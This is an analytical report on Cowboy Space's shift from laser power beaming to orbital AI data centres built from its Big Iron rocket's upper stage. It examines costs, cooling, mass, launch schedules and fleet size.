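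The amounts are clearer for some other projects. In May 2026 the Air Force hired Overview Energy, the start-up that had beamed power from an aircraft, for a year-long study costing less than $1 million. Breaking Defense reports that the study covers three cases: a possible war zone such as Guam, remote sites in places like Alaska and Greenland, and restoring power after a blackout.

The Arctic might suit Cowboy Space's original design better than Overview's. Seen from 70 degrees north, Overview's geostationary satellites would be at most about 11 degrees above the horizon, so their beams would have to cross several times as much air as a beam from overhead. Satellites in near-polar orbits pass over the Arctic every time they circle the Earth. Ground solar panels are also useless there for much of the winter, so a beam would have less competition.

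Arachne, a much larger project, never flew. Northrop Grumman had a $100 million contract for the satellite, which would have tested panels that turn sunlight into a microwave beam, and put in about $15 million of its own. The launch slipped from 2025 to late 2027, and the Air Force Research Laboratory cancelled the mission in 2025. Its programme manager, James Winter, told Breaking Defense that ground tests had already taught the team at least 99 per cent of what it wanted to know. That may be true of the hardware, but ground tests can't show whether a satellite can keep a beam on a distant receiver while heating and cooling on every orbit. The military would probably have flown the satellite anyway if it had urgently wanted power from space.

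The largest recent award is for sending power between satellites. In July 2026 the start-up Pulse announced a $40 million Space Force contract for laser systems that supply power and track objects in space. Satellites are in some ways easier to sell power to than bases, because clouds never block the beam and the only alternative is to launch more panels and batteries.

The best opportunity for Cowboy Space is probably DIU's *Space Power Beaming*, a call for proposals that closed on 22 July 2026. DIU asked for systems that send power to other satellites, to the ground, or both. Winners must demonstrate their equipment in a laboratory within 12 months and, if DIU approves the results, in orbit within 24. The goal is a working service by fiscal 2030, which begins in October 2029. DIU hasn't decided whether the government would own the system or buy the power.

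DIU prefers companies that can use demonstrations they have already planned, which would favour a company with a laser already in orbit. It also requires companies to measure the energy each receiver gets, so the winner would have to collect figures that Cowboy Space has not yet published. But DIU wants the beam to be as narrow as possible so small receivers can use it, and a narrower beam is more dangerous to the eyes. It is unclear whether Cowboy Space applied.

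### NASA's price for power from orbit

The market would be far larger if power from orbit could compete on an ordinary grid. NASA (2024) estimated the cost of two designs, each supplying two gigawatts, about as much as two nuclear reactors. Both would collect sunlight in geostationary orbit and send the power down as microwaves from 2050 to 2080. One uses a swarm of mirrors that turn to focus sunlight on solar cells. The other uses flat panels that can't turn to follow the Sun, so it produces power for less of the year.

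| | Mirror swarm | Flat panels |
|---|---|---|
| Systems needed for 2 GW | 1 | 5 |
| Share of the year generating power | 99% | 60% |
| Solar panel area | 11.5 km² | 19 km² |
| Mass in orbit | 5,900 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| Rocket launches, including upkeep | 2,321 | 3,960 |
| Cost per kWh, main estimate | $0.61 | $1.59 |
| Cost per kWh, best result from changing one assumption | $0.20 | $0.45 |
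| Cost per kWh, all favourable assumptions together | $0.03 | $0.08 |

Renewable power on the ground costs $0.02 to $0.05 per kilowatt-hour in the same comparison (Rodgers, Sotudeh and colleagues, 2024, *Space Based Solar Power Study*).

Launches make up more than 70 per cent of each design's cost, according to SpaceNews. NASA assumed $100 million per flight of SpaceX's Starship, or $1,000 per kilogram, less a 15 per cent bulk discount. At that price, the 2,321 launches for the mirror swarm would cost nearly $200 billion. Most would carry only fuel, because a Starship has to refuel in low orbit before climbing to geostationary orbit. The launch totals imply 12 refuelling flights for every load of about 100 tonnes.

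John Mankins, a former NASA official who led an earlier agency study, told SpaceNews that the main estimate combined "the worst possible of the worst possible cases from years ago". He argued that launch prices would fall well before the 2040s and that electric engines, which need far less fuel, could carry the parts up from low orbit. Mankins isn't a neutral critic, since NASA based the mirror swarm on one of his designs. But his point about engines is good, because electric propulsion would eliminate the refuelling flights.

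NASA did test such changes, and together they make both designs roughly competitive with power on the ground. They include launches at half the price, electric propulsion, solar cells that are 50 per cent efficient instead of 35, hardware that lasts 15 years instead of 10, and cheaper manufacturing and repair. Mankins thought a middling case would have been a better starting point. That is fair, and the headline figures are probably too high as a forecast. But the low figures depend on all of these improvements, and Rodgers and colleagues warn that Starship may not reach $50 million a launch even by 2050.

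Scientific American's *NASA's Hopes for Space Solar Power Are Looking Dim* raises another objection, which applies whatever launches cost. Solar panels and batteries on the ground are getting cheaper too, so a power station in orbit has to beat what they will cost decades from now.

NASA didn't assess systems in lower orbits, so the study applies only partly to the fleet Cowboy Space first proposed. Small satellites in low orbit need no refuelling flights, which would remove most of the launch cost, but they need far more hardware per kilowatt. The mirror swarm would weigh about 3 kg for every kilowatt it delivers. Reason-1 may weigh up to 225 kg and deliver 200 watts for only a minute at a time. At that weight, it would need more than 1,100 kg per kilowatt. A commercial satellite would do much better than a first prototype, but Reason-1's figure is almost 400 times the swarm's.

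### What the commercial deals commit anyone to

Industry figures from 2026 are much lower than NASA's main estimates. *Space Solar Power Is Coming Home to the Energy Industry* (Raviprasad and Agrawal, 2026) gives a target of $0.05 to $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Raviprasad and Agrawal work for the Space Frontier Foundation, which promotes the technology. They argue that the fair comparison is with power available at any hour, such as nuclear at $0.08 to $0.13 or gas plants that run only at peak times at $0.15 to $0.20. This is reasonable for a system that works at night and through cloud, but power from even NASA's cheaper design would cost three times as much as the most expensive of these. The target is also based on the price a company would need to charge to win customers, rather than on a study of costs.

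People sometimes cite Virtus Solis, a US start-up that plans to send power from orbit by microwave, as evidence of demand. At a panel in San Francisco in spring 2026, its chief executive, John Bucknell, said the company had signed terms for a first deployment of 500 megawatts, with pilot projects within 24 months. Signed terms usually come before a full contract. Enduring Planet, which lends the company money, says it has "material terms" with two customers and a memorandum of understanding with a third, and puts potential revenue from five prospective customers at more than $2 billion.

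That isn't much for power stations of this size. At the $0.035 per kilowatt-hour that Virtus Solis projects, $2 billion would pay for about 13 years of output from one 500-megawatt station.

The company's technology is also at an early stage. The Department of Energy's *CX-270832* (2025) describes a department-funded project to send just over one kilowatt across 200 metres on the ground. The first deployment would have to send about 500,000 times as much power, and from orbit. The terms suggest that some customers would like power at that price, but not that anyone can supply it.

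Meta's agreement with Overview Energy is somewhat better evidence, because Meta is helping to pay for Overview's test in orbit in 2028, according to the Space Frontier Foundation's *Space Solar Power Draws New Energy, Defense, and Data Center Demand* (2026). In April 2026 Meta reserved up to one gigawatt, although Bloomberg Government's *Meta Seeks to Power Data Centers With Energy Beamed From Space* (2026) called Overview's power station "still hypothetical", and Quartz (2026) reported that neither company gave financial details. Overview's first commercial satellite, due in 2030, is to supply power on the scale of a megawatt, so it would take about a thousand of them to supply a gigawatt.

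### Why computing looked better

Beaming power to the ground was hard to finance. Start-ups in space-based solar power raised a total of $130 million from 2021 to the end of 2025, according to a count by the research firm Quilty for Breaking Defense. Cowboy Space raised more than twice that in a single round in May 2026, after making rockets and data centres the main part of its plan.

The change also makes engineering sense. The satellite that could supply a remote base would use about 130 kilowatts to power its laser and deliver 10 to the ground. Computer chips on the same satellite could use nearly all of the 130 kilowatts. They could also work over oceans and clouds, and nobody would have to keep people clear of a beam.

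The results are easy to send down. A thousand-word answer from an AI model is about six kilobytes, so a 100-megabit-per-second link could deliver about 2,000 a second. Jobs that need large amounts of data sent up first, such as training a model on video, would be harder.

Computing makes cooling harder because chips turn practically all of their energy into heat, while a power laser sends some of its energy away as light. The satellite in the example would need about 370 square metres of radiator instead of 230. It would also have to carry expensive chips that are hard to repair.

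The change also puts the company in competition with cheaper power. A remote base might pay dollars for a kilowatt-hour, whereas a data centre on the ground can often buy one for a few cents. Cowboy Space is betting that AI companies will soon struggle to get enough power at any price. The Space Frontier Foundation's bulletin gives some support for this, reporting that a grid connection can take up to four years and that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026. A satellite avoids both problems, but it needs a launch, and launches are also scarce.

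### From the Galactic Brain to Reason-2

Cowboy Space announced the Galactic Brain in December 2025, a month after Google announced Suncatcher. Computing was then an addition to the power business, but by May 2026 it had overtaken power. In September the company leased a factory to build data-centre spacecraft, according to Boyle (2026) in *Cowboy Space leases Seattle-area site to build orbital data centers*. In October Woodburn quoted Yaffe, the chief operating officer, as saying the aim was to put a lot of power in orbit, "in our case to power chips".

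The first test of the new plan is Reason-2, due to launch in 2027. It will carry graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Commercial and government customers will use it for computing, including processing weather data for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency that runs US weather satellites.

Weather data is a sensible choice because satellites collect a lot of it in orbit. A computer there could detect a developing storm and send down a short warning before the full images arrive, which would be useful even if electricity in orbit were no cheaper than on the ground. It is unclear how the data would reach Reason-2. If NOAA had to send it up from the ground, most of the advantage would disappear.

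Starcloud's first spacecraft, Starcloud-1, has run AI on a data-centre chip since late 2025, and Google's prototype followed in October 2026, so Reason-2 won't be the first satellite to do this. But Starcloud-1's single H100 uses at most about 700 watts, and Cowboy Space's planned data centres would use more than a thousand times that. Reason-2 could add something new if it kept several chips busy for months and customers paid for the results. It is unclear whether Reason-2 is a renamed version of the commercial Galactic Brain satellite, which was once planned for early 2027.

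### What is left for the laser?

Cowboy Space plans to put its data centres in the dawn-dusk orbit, where sunlight is near-constant, so they won't need to receive power from other satellites. They also won't need to beam power to the ground.

Reason-1's pointing system could still help with the data centres' laser links, since a team that can keep a beam on a 10-metre receiver from 550 km has solved much of the problem of aiming them. But a laser of about a watt would have been enough for that purpose alone, and far easier to cool.

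The laser may now be most valuable for helping the company win government work. A successful test would give it a strong case for military contracts, including any that follow from DIU's programme.

A data-centre satellite could also deliver much more power to the ground than Reason-1. With a megawatt of electricity and the same mid-range efficiency of about 7 per cent, it could deliver some 70 kilowatts. The company would have to fit a far more powerful laser and solve the safety problems that come with it. It would also have to find a customer willing to pay more for those 70 kilowatts than AI companies would pay to use the whole megawatt in orbit.

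## How is the Big Iron rocket meant to become a data centre?

Cowboy Space wants the upper stage of its Big Iron rocket to carry five racks of AI processors into orbit, unfold solar wings and stay there as a satellite. The announced size leaves ample room for the solar cells needed to produce a megawatt. Cooling is a bigger problem, because the stage's steel skin could probably shed only about a quarter of the heat. The rocket is also a long way from flying, as the company tested its engine's combustion chamber in October 2026 but has yet to fire a complete engine.

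### What Cowboy Space unveiled

Bhatt presented the design on 26 October at a company event in Palo Alto, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Cowboy Space's Big Iron Turns a Rocket's Upper Stage* (2026). Big Iron is the name of both the rocket and the satellite it turns into. The rocket would be 86 metres tall and 4.7 metres wide, according to Matnazarov's *AQŞ kosmosda ulkan hisoblaş tarmoğini yaratmoqçi* (2026), published by the Uzbek news site Kun.uz. Its body would be stainless steel, which is heavy but cheap and easy to weld.

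Nine engines called Clydesdales would power the first stage, and a tenth would power the upper stage. They burn methane with liquid oxygen. The nine would each produce 300,000 pounds of thrust, for a total of 2.7 million pounds, about 60 per cent more than SpaceX's Falcon 9, which has the same arrangement of engines. Woodburn says the rocket could carry more than 15,000 kg to a sun-synchronous orbit, the kind of near-polar orbit that includes the dawn-dusk orbit. The first stage would return and fly again, and the company's animation shows it landing on a platform at sea. Wall (2026) reports in *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers* that the first flight is due in late 2028.

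The company had already outlined the satellite in its May application to the FCC, which SatNews (2026) summarised. The company told the agency then that the design was unfinished.

| | May 2026 application | October 2026 unveiling |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 megawatt | About 1 megawatt |
| Processors | Just under 800 GPUs | Five racks of Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs |
| Mass | 20,000 to 25,000 kg per satellite | More than 15,000 kg carried to orbit |
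| Size in orbit | The FCC asked for it in August | 132 m by 73 m |
| Orbit | Dawn-dusk, 700 to 1,000 km | Dawn-dusk |

The two descriptions of the processors may refer to much the same computer. A standard Vera Rubin rack holds 72 processor packages, each with two large chips. Five racks therefore hold 360 packages, or 720 chips, which is reasonably close to "just under 800". Five racks sharing a megawatt would get up to 200 kilowatts each, roughly what such a rack draws at full load.

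It is less clear how much of this hardware Nvidia would adapt for space. In May, Cowboy Space planned to use Nvidia's Space-1 Vera Rubin module, which Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* describes as a dedicated space-rated platform. The reports from October mention only racks of Vera Rubin GPUs, which could mean either that module or equipment much like what Nvidia sells for data centres on the ground.

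### From the launch pad to the first computing job

On most flights, the upper stage has no further use once it releases its satellite, even though the rocket has burned a great deal of propellant to get the stage's tanks, skin and engine into orbit. Cowboy Space wants to use that hardware by combining the stage and the satellite. Data Center Frontier's *Cowboy Space and the Case for Orbital AI Data Centers* explains that this also removes the need for a separate satellite body and the adapter that joins it to the rocket.

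The company has described the main parts of the sequence. With the steps that any such stage would need, it would go roughly like this:

1. The first stage lifts the rocket for a few minutes, separates and flies back to land. The upper stage's single engine carries on to orbit.
2. The upper stage shuts down its engine and vents the methane and oxygen left in its tanks.
3. Nitrogen, which kept the stage under pressure during the launch, pushes out the solar wings.
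4. Pumps move ammonia between the processors and the steel skin, which gives off their heat as infrared light.
5. Operators switch on the racks, connect the satellite to the ground by laser and start sending it work.

Rocket tanks need gas pressure to push propellant steadily into the engine's pumps and to keep their thin walls from buckling. Many rockets use helium for this. Nitrogen is seven times as heavy as helium for the same volume and pressure, and some of it dissolves in liquid oxygen. Using the nitrogen to open the satellite's wings as well may justify those drawbacks, because the satellite then needs fewer motors. But if a wing jammed halfway, with no crew there to free it, the satellite could lose much of its power.

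Ammonia is a proven coolant in space, where the International Space Station uses it to carry heat to its outside radiators. Woodburn reports that Big Iron's ammonia also serves as a propellant. Since the main engines burn methane, the ammonia presumably feeds small thrusters that adjust the orbit. The US Air Force tested a 26-kilowatt ammonia thruster in orbit in 1999. Ammonia that leaves through a thruster can no longer cool the satellite, so the satellite would need to carry enough for both jobs. A leak would threaten both cooling and propulsion.

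The skin's change of role is more drastic. During launch, the steel around the oxygen tank is at about minus 183 degrees Celsius, well below the minus 78 at which the ammonia coolant freezes. Any coolant pipes attached to that part of the skin would have to stay empty until the tank had drained and warmed up. Between launch and its working temperature, the steel would warm by about 240 degrees, and a 20-metre section would grow by about 7 cm. The pipes and their joints would have to stretch with it without cracking.

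### Enough sunlight for a megawatt

With sunlight of 1,361 watts per square metre and cells that are 30 per cent efficient, a megawatt needs an area of:

1,000,000 ÷ (1,361 × 0.30) ≈ 2,450 square metres

That is about a third of a football pitch. A rectangle of 132 by 73 metres covers more than 9,600 square metres, nearly four times as much. The wings could have large gaps, or the company could use cheaper silicon cells, which at 20 per cent efficiency would need about 3,700 square metres. Even if wiring losses, power for the pumps and years of radiation damage raised that by half, the cells would still fit.

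Unfolding the wings will be harder than finding room for them. Big Iron would have to open by itself to a larger size than the International Space Station, which is 109 metres long and took astronauts more than a decade to assemble. SpaceX's planned AI1 satellite would have 120 kilowatts of computing and a wingspan of 70 metres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*. Big Iron would have about eight times the power and nearly twice the span.

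In a dawn-dusk orbit at a height of 700 to 1,000 km, the satellite would also pass through the Earth's shadow for two or three months a year, for up to about 19 minutes on each lap. Supplying a megawatt for 15 minutes takes 250 kilowatt-hours, which would require more than a tonne of batteries. The company could save weight by pausing most of the processors instead, but the chips and their cooling system would then heat up and cool down about 14 times a day.

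### Too little skin for the heat

The satellite has to radiate away nearly all of the processors' megawatt as heat. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount a surface can shed:

heat per square metre = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴

Emissivity is how well a surface radiates heat compared with a perfect radiator. The temperature is in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. A well-coated surface has an emissivity of about 0.9 and radiates about 605 watts per square metre at 330 kelvins, or 57 degrees Celsius. Radiating a megawatt of heat therefore takes about 1,650 square metres if only one side of the surface faces space.

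Big Iron's skin has an area far smaller than 1,650 square metres. A cylinder 4.7 metres wide has a circumference of 14.8 metres, so it would have to be 112 metres long to provide that much area, and the entire rocket is only 86 metres tall. Widening the stage would help, but the company wants to move it by road, which limits its width.

None of the reports gives the length of the upper stage. On a Falcon 9, the upper stage and nose make up nearly 40 per cent of the height. The same proportion would give Big Iron an upper section of about 33 metres, so 30 metres is a reasonable guess.

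| Surface at 57 °C | Area of its side | Heat it could shed |
|---|---|---|
| Upper stage, if 20 m long | 295 m² | 180 kW |
| Upper stage, if 30 m long | 440 m² | 270 kW |
| Upper stage, if 40 m long | 590 m² | 360 kW |
| Whole rocket, 86 m long | 1,270 m² | 770 kW |
| Radiator for one megawatt | 1,650 m² | 1,000 kW |

At 30 metres, the skin could cool slightly more than one of the five racks. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores the heat the skin would absorb from the Sun and the Earth. The radiators in Landis's lunar power station, which work at lower temperatures, would shed only about 350 watts per square metre. At that rate, shedding a megawatt would require nearly 2,900 square metres.

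A hotter skin would radiate more heat, but it would have to reach about 185 degrees Celsius to shed a megawatt from 440 square metres. Chips can't run that hot, and ammonia can't exist as a liquid above 132 degrees. A heat pump, which works like a refrigerator, could keep the skin hotter than the chips, but even a perfect one would use about 40 per cent as much power as the processors, and that power would also turn into heat.

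Steel isn't a very good material for a radiator either. Bare stainless steel has an emissivity of perhaps 0.1 to 0.3, so the company would have to coat it with something that survives the cold of the tanks and the heat of ascent. Steel also conducts heat poorly. If the skin is 2 mm thick and the coolant pipes are 10 cm apart, the steel midway between the pipes would be about 25 degrees cooler than the steel at the pipes. Placing the pipes 5 cm apart would reduce the difference to about six degrees, but would require nearly 9 km of pipe. A speck of debris could puncture the pipe at any point, so the system would need valves to isolate leaks.

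The cooling system also has to move the heat from the racks to the skin. If the liquid ammonia warmed by 15 degrees as it passed through the racks, the pumps would have to circulate about 14 kg of it a second. Letting it boil would cut that to about 1 kg a second, because ammonia absorbs much more heat when it boils. But bubbles don't rise in weightlessness, which makes a boiling coolant harder to control.

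Woodburn and Matnazarov both describe the skin as the radiator, and neither mentions another radiator. If the company intends to run all five racks continuously, it must be planning additional cooling. Separate radiator panels are the most obvious option. They could radiate from both faces, so about 600 square metres of panel would handle the remaining 730 kilowatts. The satellite's outline has room for them beside the solar cells. But they would be the sort of extra metal that Yaffe says the design avoids. Yaffe told Woodburn that a company that builds a separate satellite ends up "paying for that same metal twice".

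The solar wings could shed some of the heat instead. In sunlight, wings of 2,450 square metres would reach about 33 degrees Celsius. If they also had to shed the megawatt of heat from the processors, they would reach about 64 degrees. The cells might then lose 5 to 10 per cent of their output, which the company could make up for with slightly larger wings. The greater difficulty is that coolant would have to flow through thin, folded structures that open in space.

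In an opinion article for Via Satellite, *Thermodynamics Does Not Care About Your Form Factor*, Cefalo (2026) complains that spacecraft teams usually ask too late where the heat will go. Cowboy Space has at least considered this from the start. It now needs to publish a radiator area and a working temperature so that outsiders can check whether the cooling would be sufficient.

### Do the 15 tonnes include the stage?

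Whether the design is plausible depends partly on whether the 15-tonne figure includes the rocket stage, and the reports suggest different answers. Matnazarov gives the satellite's own mass as about 15 tonnes, which would include the stage. Woodburn says each vehicle is designed to "carry" more than 15,000 kg, which sounds like cargo.

A rough estimate of the parts' weight favours cargo. It uses the weight of Nvidia's previous generation of racks and typical weights for solar wings and radiators. SpaceX's Starship uses about 4 mm of steel on tanks nearly twice as wide, so the stage's skin is probably about 2 mm thick.

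| Part | Assumption | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Five racks | 1.4 tonnes each | 7 tonnes |
| Solar wings | 2,450 m² at 2 to 3 kg per m² | 5 to 7 tonnes |
| Extra radiators | 600 m² at 5 to 10 kg per m² | 3 to 6 tonnes |
| Equipment carried by the stage | Sum of the above | 15 to 20 tonnes |
| Skin of the stage | 440 m² of 2 mm steel | 7 tonnes |
| Engine and tank ends | Rough guess | 2 tonnes |
| Whole satellite | Sum of everything | 24 to 29 tonnes |

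The lower figures fit both announcements. With them, the equipment weighs 15 tonnes and the whole satellite weighs 24, within the 20 to 25 tonnes that the company gave in May. If the whole satellite weighs 15 tonnes, its engineers would have to make it little more than half as heavy as these figures suggest.

The rocket's thrust also suggests that the 15 tonnes exclude the upper stage. A Falcon 9 that lands its first stage can put about 17 tonnes of satellites into a low orbit, along with an empty upper stage of about four tonnes. Big Iron has 60 per cent more thrust, so it might manage 33 tonnes, including its upper stage. Reaching a higher, near-polar orbit would cut that by about a quarter, to 25 tonnes. That is well above 15, so Matnazarov's figure may simply be the rocket's cargo capacity.

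By these estimates, using the skin as a radiator would replace about 220 square metres of two-sided panels weighing between one and two tonnes. That is a useful saving on a 24-tonne satellite, but extra weight elsewhere may offset it. Rockets usually drop the nose section that covers their cargo within a few minutes, once the air is thin enough, to avoid carrying it to orbit. Keeping that section as a radiator could add about three tonnes of steel to Big Iron, while dropping it would shrink the radiator by more than a third.

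### Working inside a used rocket stage

An upper stage normally reaches orbit with some propellant left over, and abandoned stages have exploded when their tanks or batteries failed. Operators usually prevent this by venting the tanks and draining the batteries. Big Iron could vent its methane and oxygen, preferably before it opened the wings, because escaping gas would push on them. But a working data centre would still need charged batteries and ammonia, which at 57 degrees Celsius would be at about 24 times atmospheric pressure.

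The racks would have to survive the launch. Google's prototype came through a similar launch with four AI chips on board, and at least one of them worked afterwards. A Vera Rubin rack is much heavier and full of electrical connectors and liquid-cooling joints. A joint that loosened slightly could leak for years. Engineers can shake-test a single rack on the ground fairly easily, but testing the full stage with all five racks inside takes a far larger rig.

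Big Iron would be exposed to more radiation than Google's planned satellites. In Google's tests, the memory began to behave irregularly at more than two and a half times the dose expected over five years at around 650 km. The dose rises with altitude in this range, so at 1,000 km most or all of that margin could disappear. Big Iron's steel skin would help, since 2 mm of steel stops roughly as much radiation as 6 mm of aluminium, but it would do little against the fastest particles, which can flip bits in memory. Google tested its own TPUs, so Cowboy Space would also need to test Nvidia's chips.

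Technicians in an ordinary data centre replace broken parts every day. If 5 per cent of Big Iron's processor packages failed each year, about 280 of the 360 would still work after five years. The company could tolerate that by shifting work to the rest. A failed pump or power converter would be more serious, because it could shut down a whole rack or the entire satellite. Astronauts on the International Space Station replaced failed ammonia pumps in 2010 and 2013, but Big Iron will have no crew. It would need spare pumps, and separate cooling loops so that one leak didn't stop all five racks.

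### Getting data in and out

Putting five racks in one body gives Cowboy Space an advantage over Google's design, because ordinary cables could connect hundreds of processors inside Big Iron, while Google relies on laser links between satellites. A large AI model that answers users' questions fits comfortably on one rack, so a single satellite could run it without links to others. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of processors, so it would require connecting dozens of satellites or more.

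The satellites would mainly use lasers to communicate with each other and with the ground, according to SatNews. Clouds block these links, as they do power beams. With many satellites in orbit, one with a clear view of the ground could pass on data for another. The first satellite wouldn't have that option unless it used someone else's network. It could be in view of a station near the North Pole for perhaps 12 minutes on each of its 14 or so daily orbits, which is less than three hours a day even without cloud. A lone satellite would therefore be better suited to jobs that can wait than to live conversations with an AI model.

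The wings make the laser links harder to aim. Long, light structures sway slowly whenever a satellite turns, and the lasers have to stay on target while the satellite's body moves. Reason-1 is much smaller and stiffer, so its pointing system has less of this motion to correct.

### What the October engine test covered

Cowboy Space tested the combustion chamber of a Clydesdale engine at NASA's Stennis Space Center in the week before the unveiling. Woodburn said about 30 people built and tested the chamber in 90 days. Yaffe said the company, which announced its rocket only in May, was "almost a year ahead of schedule".

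Methane and oxygen mix and burn in the combustion chamber. A test can show that they ignite reliably, burn steadily and don't melt the walls. Uneven burning can set off pressure waves strong enough to destroy an engine within a second, so it makes sense to test this early. But Woodburn doesn't report how long the chamber fired, what pressure it reached or whether it was full size, details that would show how demanding the test was.

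The pumps are at least as difficult. At 300,000 pounds of thrust, each engine would burn about 400 kg of propellant a second. Its pumps would need several megawatts to force that much liquid into the chamber, more power than the finished data centre would generate. In an early chamber test, engineers can use high-pressure tanks on the test stand instead of pumps.

In the same week, NASA fired a complete RS-25 engine, the type that powers its Moon rocket, at the same centre (Black, 2026, *NASA Conducts RS-25 Engine Test in Support of Future Artemis Missions*). Cowboy Space hopes to fire a complete engine of its own in 2027. The upper stage needs another version of the engine that can start in near-vacuum, usually with a larger nozzle.

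| Test | What it would show | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Combustion chamber | The propellants ignite and burn steadily | Done in October |
| Complete engine | The pumps, valves and chamber work together | Hoped for in 2027 |
| Whole stage on a test stand | The tanks and pipes feed the engines properly | No test reported |
| Racks and cooling in a vacuum chamber | The satellite can shed its heat | No test reported |
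| Unfolding the wings | They open fully and produce power | No test reported |
| First flight | The rocket reaches orbit and the stage starts work | Planned for late 2028 |

Even rockets that have flown can need more testing of their upper stages. *NASA to Support Blue Origin New Glenn Rocket Testing, Advance Artemis* (Low, 2026) reports that NASA agreed in July 2026 to let Blue Origin fire the second stage of its New Glenn rocket at Stennis. An upper-stage fault on New Glenn's most recent flight had left a satellite in an orbit too low to recover from (Foust, 2026, *Rolling their own*).

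Foust thinks Cowboy Space may be underestimating the task. He says the same of AST SpaceMobile, a satellite phone company that also announced its own rocket this autumn. But AST will use engines that Firefly Aerospace has developed, while Cowboy Space has to design an engine as well as a rocket, and then turn part of that rocket into a satellite.

The company can't test everything on the ground. NASA's largest vacuum chamber, in Ohio, is about 30 metres wide and 37 metres tall, so a 30-metre stage might fit inside with its wings folded. No chamber could hold it with the wings open, and wings built for weightlessness would probably sag or break under their own weight on the ground. The company could first test a smaller set of wings and radiators on an ordinary satellite. Reason-2 would suit this, because it will already have processors to cool.

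In May the company planned to carry a one-megawatt data centre on its first launch. New rockets often fail on their first flight, and a failure would destroy five racks of expensive processors. It would be safer to replace most of the processors in the upper stage with heaters for that flight. Heaters can produce the same heat for a tiny fraction of the price, so the flight could still test the wings, pumps and skin at full power.

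## Could the company launch, license and pay for 20,000 satellites?

Cowboy Space has a fair chance of getting a licence for its fleet, because in November 2026 the FCC approved a SpaceX system up to 50 times as large. Launching and paying for the satellites will be far harder. A fleet of 20,000 would need about 11 launches a day just to replace satellites as they wear out, while the whole world currently launches slightly less than one rocket a day. The chips alone would cost about a thousand times what the company has raised. A fleet of a few hundred is more plausible, but it would still need Big Iron to fly about once a week.

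### Why build a rocket?

Cowboy Space may not be able to buy the launches it needs. According to Foust, SpaceX is phasing out Falcon 9, which carried Reason-1, first for rideshare customers and soon for all commercial customers. Many people in the industry expect SpaceX to keep most flights of Starship, Falcon 9's successor, for its own satellites. Blue Origin's New Glenn hasn't flown since an explosion on its launch pad in May 2026 and won't return before early 2027. United Launch Alliance's Vulcan failed in mid-November on its first mission in nine months.

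Yaffe told Woodburn that launch capacity is "at a premium right now, if available at all". The title of SatNews' *Cowboy Space Built a Rocket Because It Couldn't Find One* (2026) sums up the company's reasoning, although the company has not yet built the rocket.

The launch shortage may not last. New Glenn and Vulcan should be flying again well before Big Iron is due. On 14 November SpaceX caught a Starship upper stage at its launch site for the first time, a step towards reusing them. If SpaceX sells cheap Starship flights to everyone, Cowboy Space will have spent years on a rocket it didn't need. Otherwise, a company without its own rocket will struggle to launch a large fleet at any price.

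Big Iron can't help with the next mission. Reason-2 needs a ride in 2027, while the shortage is at its worst.

### A first flight in 2028

The company is aiming for its rocket's first flight in December 2028, according to Nexithon Technologies. That is about two and a half years after it announced the rocket. Most comparable rockets have taken much longer.

| Rocket | Announced | First reached orbit | Time taken | Development cost |
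|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9, original version | 2005 | June 2010 | Just under 5 years | About $300 million |
| Vulcan | 2015 | January 2024 | Nearly 9 years | Not published |
| New Glenn | 2016 | January 2025 | Over 8 years | $2.5 billion, as estimated in 2017 |
| Zhuque-3 | 2023 | December 2025 | About 2 years | Not published |
| Big Iron | May 2026 | Planned for December 2028 | About 2.5 years | Not published |

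Zhuque-3, from the Chinese company LandSpace, is the most encouraging precedent. It is also a stainless-steel rocket with nine methane engines on its first stage. But LandSpace had been firing earlier versions of those engines since 2019 and had already reached orbit with a smaller rocket. SpaceX had a similar head start with Falcon 9, whose engine came from the small Falcon 1. Cowboy Space has never flown a rocket or fired a complete engine.

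In slides for the FCC, Yaffe (2026) scheduled a full-length engine firing for the summer of 2027, which would leave about 18 months until the first flight. Blue Origin's large methane engine was first fired in October 2017 but didn't fly until January 2024. The slides also show that in June 2026 the company had about 45 employees and still had to secure a launch pad. They include a warning to investors: "Launch vehicle development is an inherently high-risk endeavor".

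AST SpaceMobile's deal with Firefly makes Foust's doubts about both AST and Cowboy Space easier to understand. AST will pay Firefly $1.3 billion: $800 million for a licence to make Firefly's engines, $250 million for the engines of its first three rockets, and $250 million for engineering help. That is more than three times what Cowboy Space has raised in total, and AST still has to build the rest of the rocket. AST also hopes to fly in 2028.

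Cowboy Space defends its schedule by citing proven designs and the quick work on its combustion chamber. But Yaffe told Woodburn that the company has "a lot of executing to do", and Bhatt has said that a lot has to go right.

Even experienced companies miss their dates. In January 2026, Ars Technica's *Rocket Report* (2026) listed its 20 most anticipated launches and landings of the year, and by July only one had happened. It would not be unusual for Big Iron's first flight to slip to 2030 or later.

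### Eleven launches a day

Each Big Iron launch puts one satellite in orbit, so 20,000 satellites take 20,000 launches. The company's application to the FCC gives a working life of five years, according to New Space Economy's *Cowboy Space Seeks FCC Approval for Stampede Orbital Data Centers* (2026). If every satellite lasts that long, keeping the fleet full takes:

20,000 ÷ 5 = 4,000 launches a year, or about 11 a day

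The world made about 320 orbital launches in 2025. Falcon 9 made about 165 of them, and it took 14 years from its first flight to pass 100 launches in a year. The table shows how large a fleet different launch rates could sustain.

| Launches a year | Comparison | Satellites in orbit | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | One a week | 260 | 0.26 GW |
| 165 | Falcon 9 in 2025 | 825 | 0.8 GW |
| 320 | All rockets in 2025 | 1,600 | 1.6 GW |
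| 4,000 | The full Stampede fleet | 20,000 | 20 GW |

If Big Iron launched as often as the busiest rocket in history, Cowboy Space could keep about 4 per cent of its planned fleet in orbit. That would still be a large business, with about as much power as a nuclear reactor.

The company wants to launch several times a day from sites it calls Trailheads, each with about four pads. SpaceX's fastest time to get a Falcon 9 pad ready for the next launch is a little over two days. At two days per pad, 11 launches a day would take 22 pads, or six Trailheads. SatNews reported that the Pentagon recently guaranteed a $150 million loan for the start-up Stoke Space's second Florida pad. If Cowboy Space's pads cost about that much each, 22 would cost more than $3 billion.

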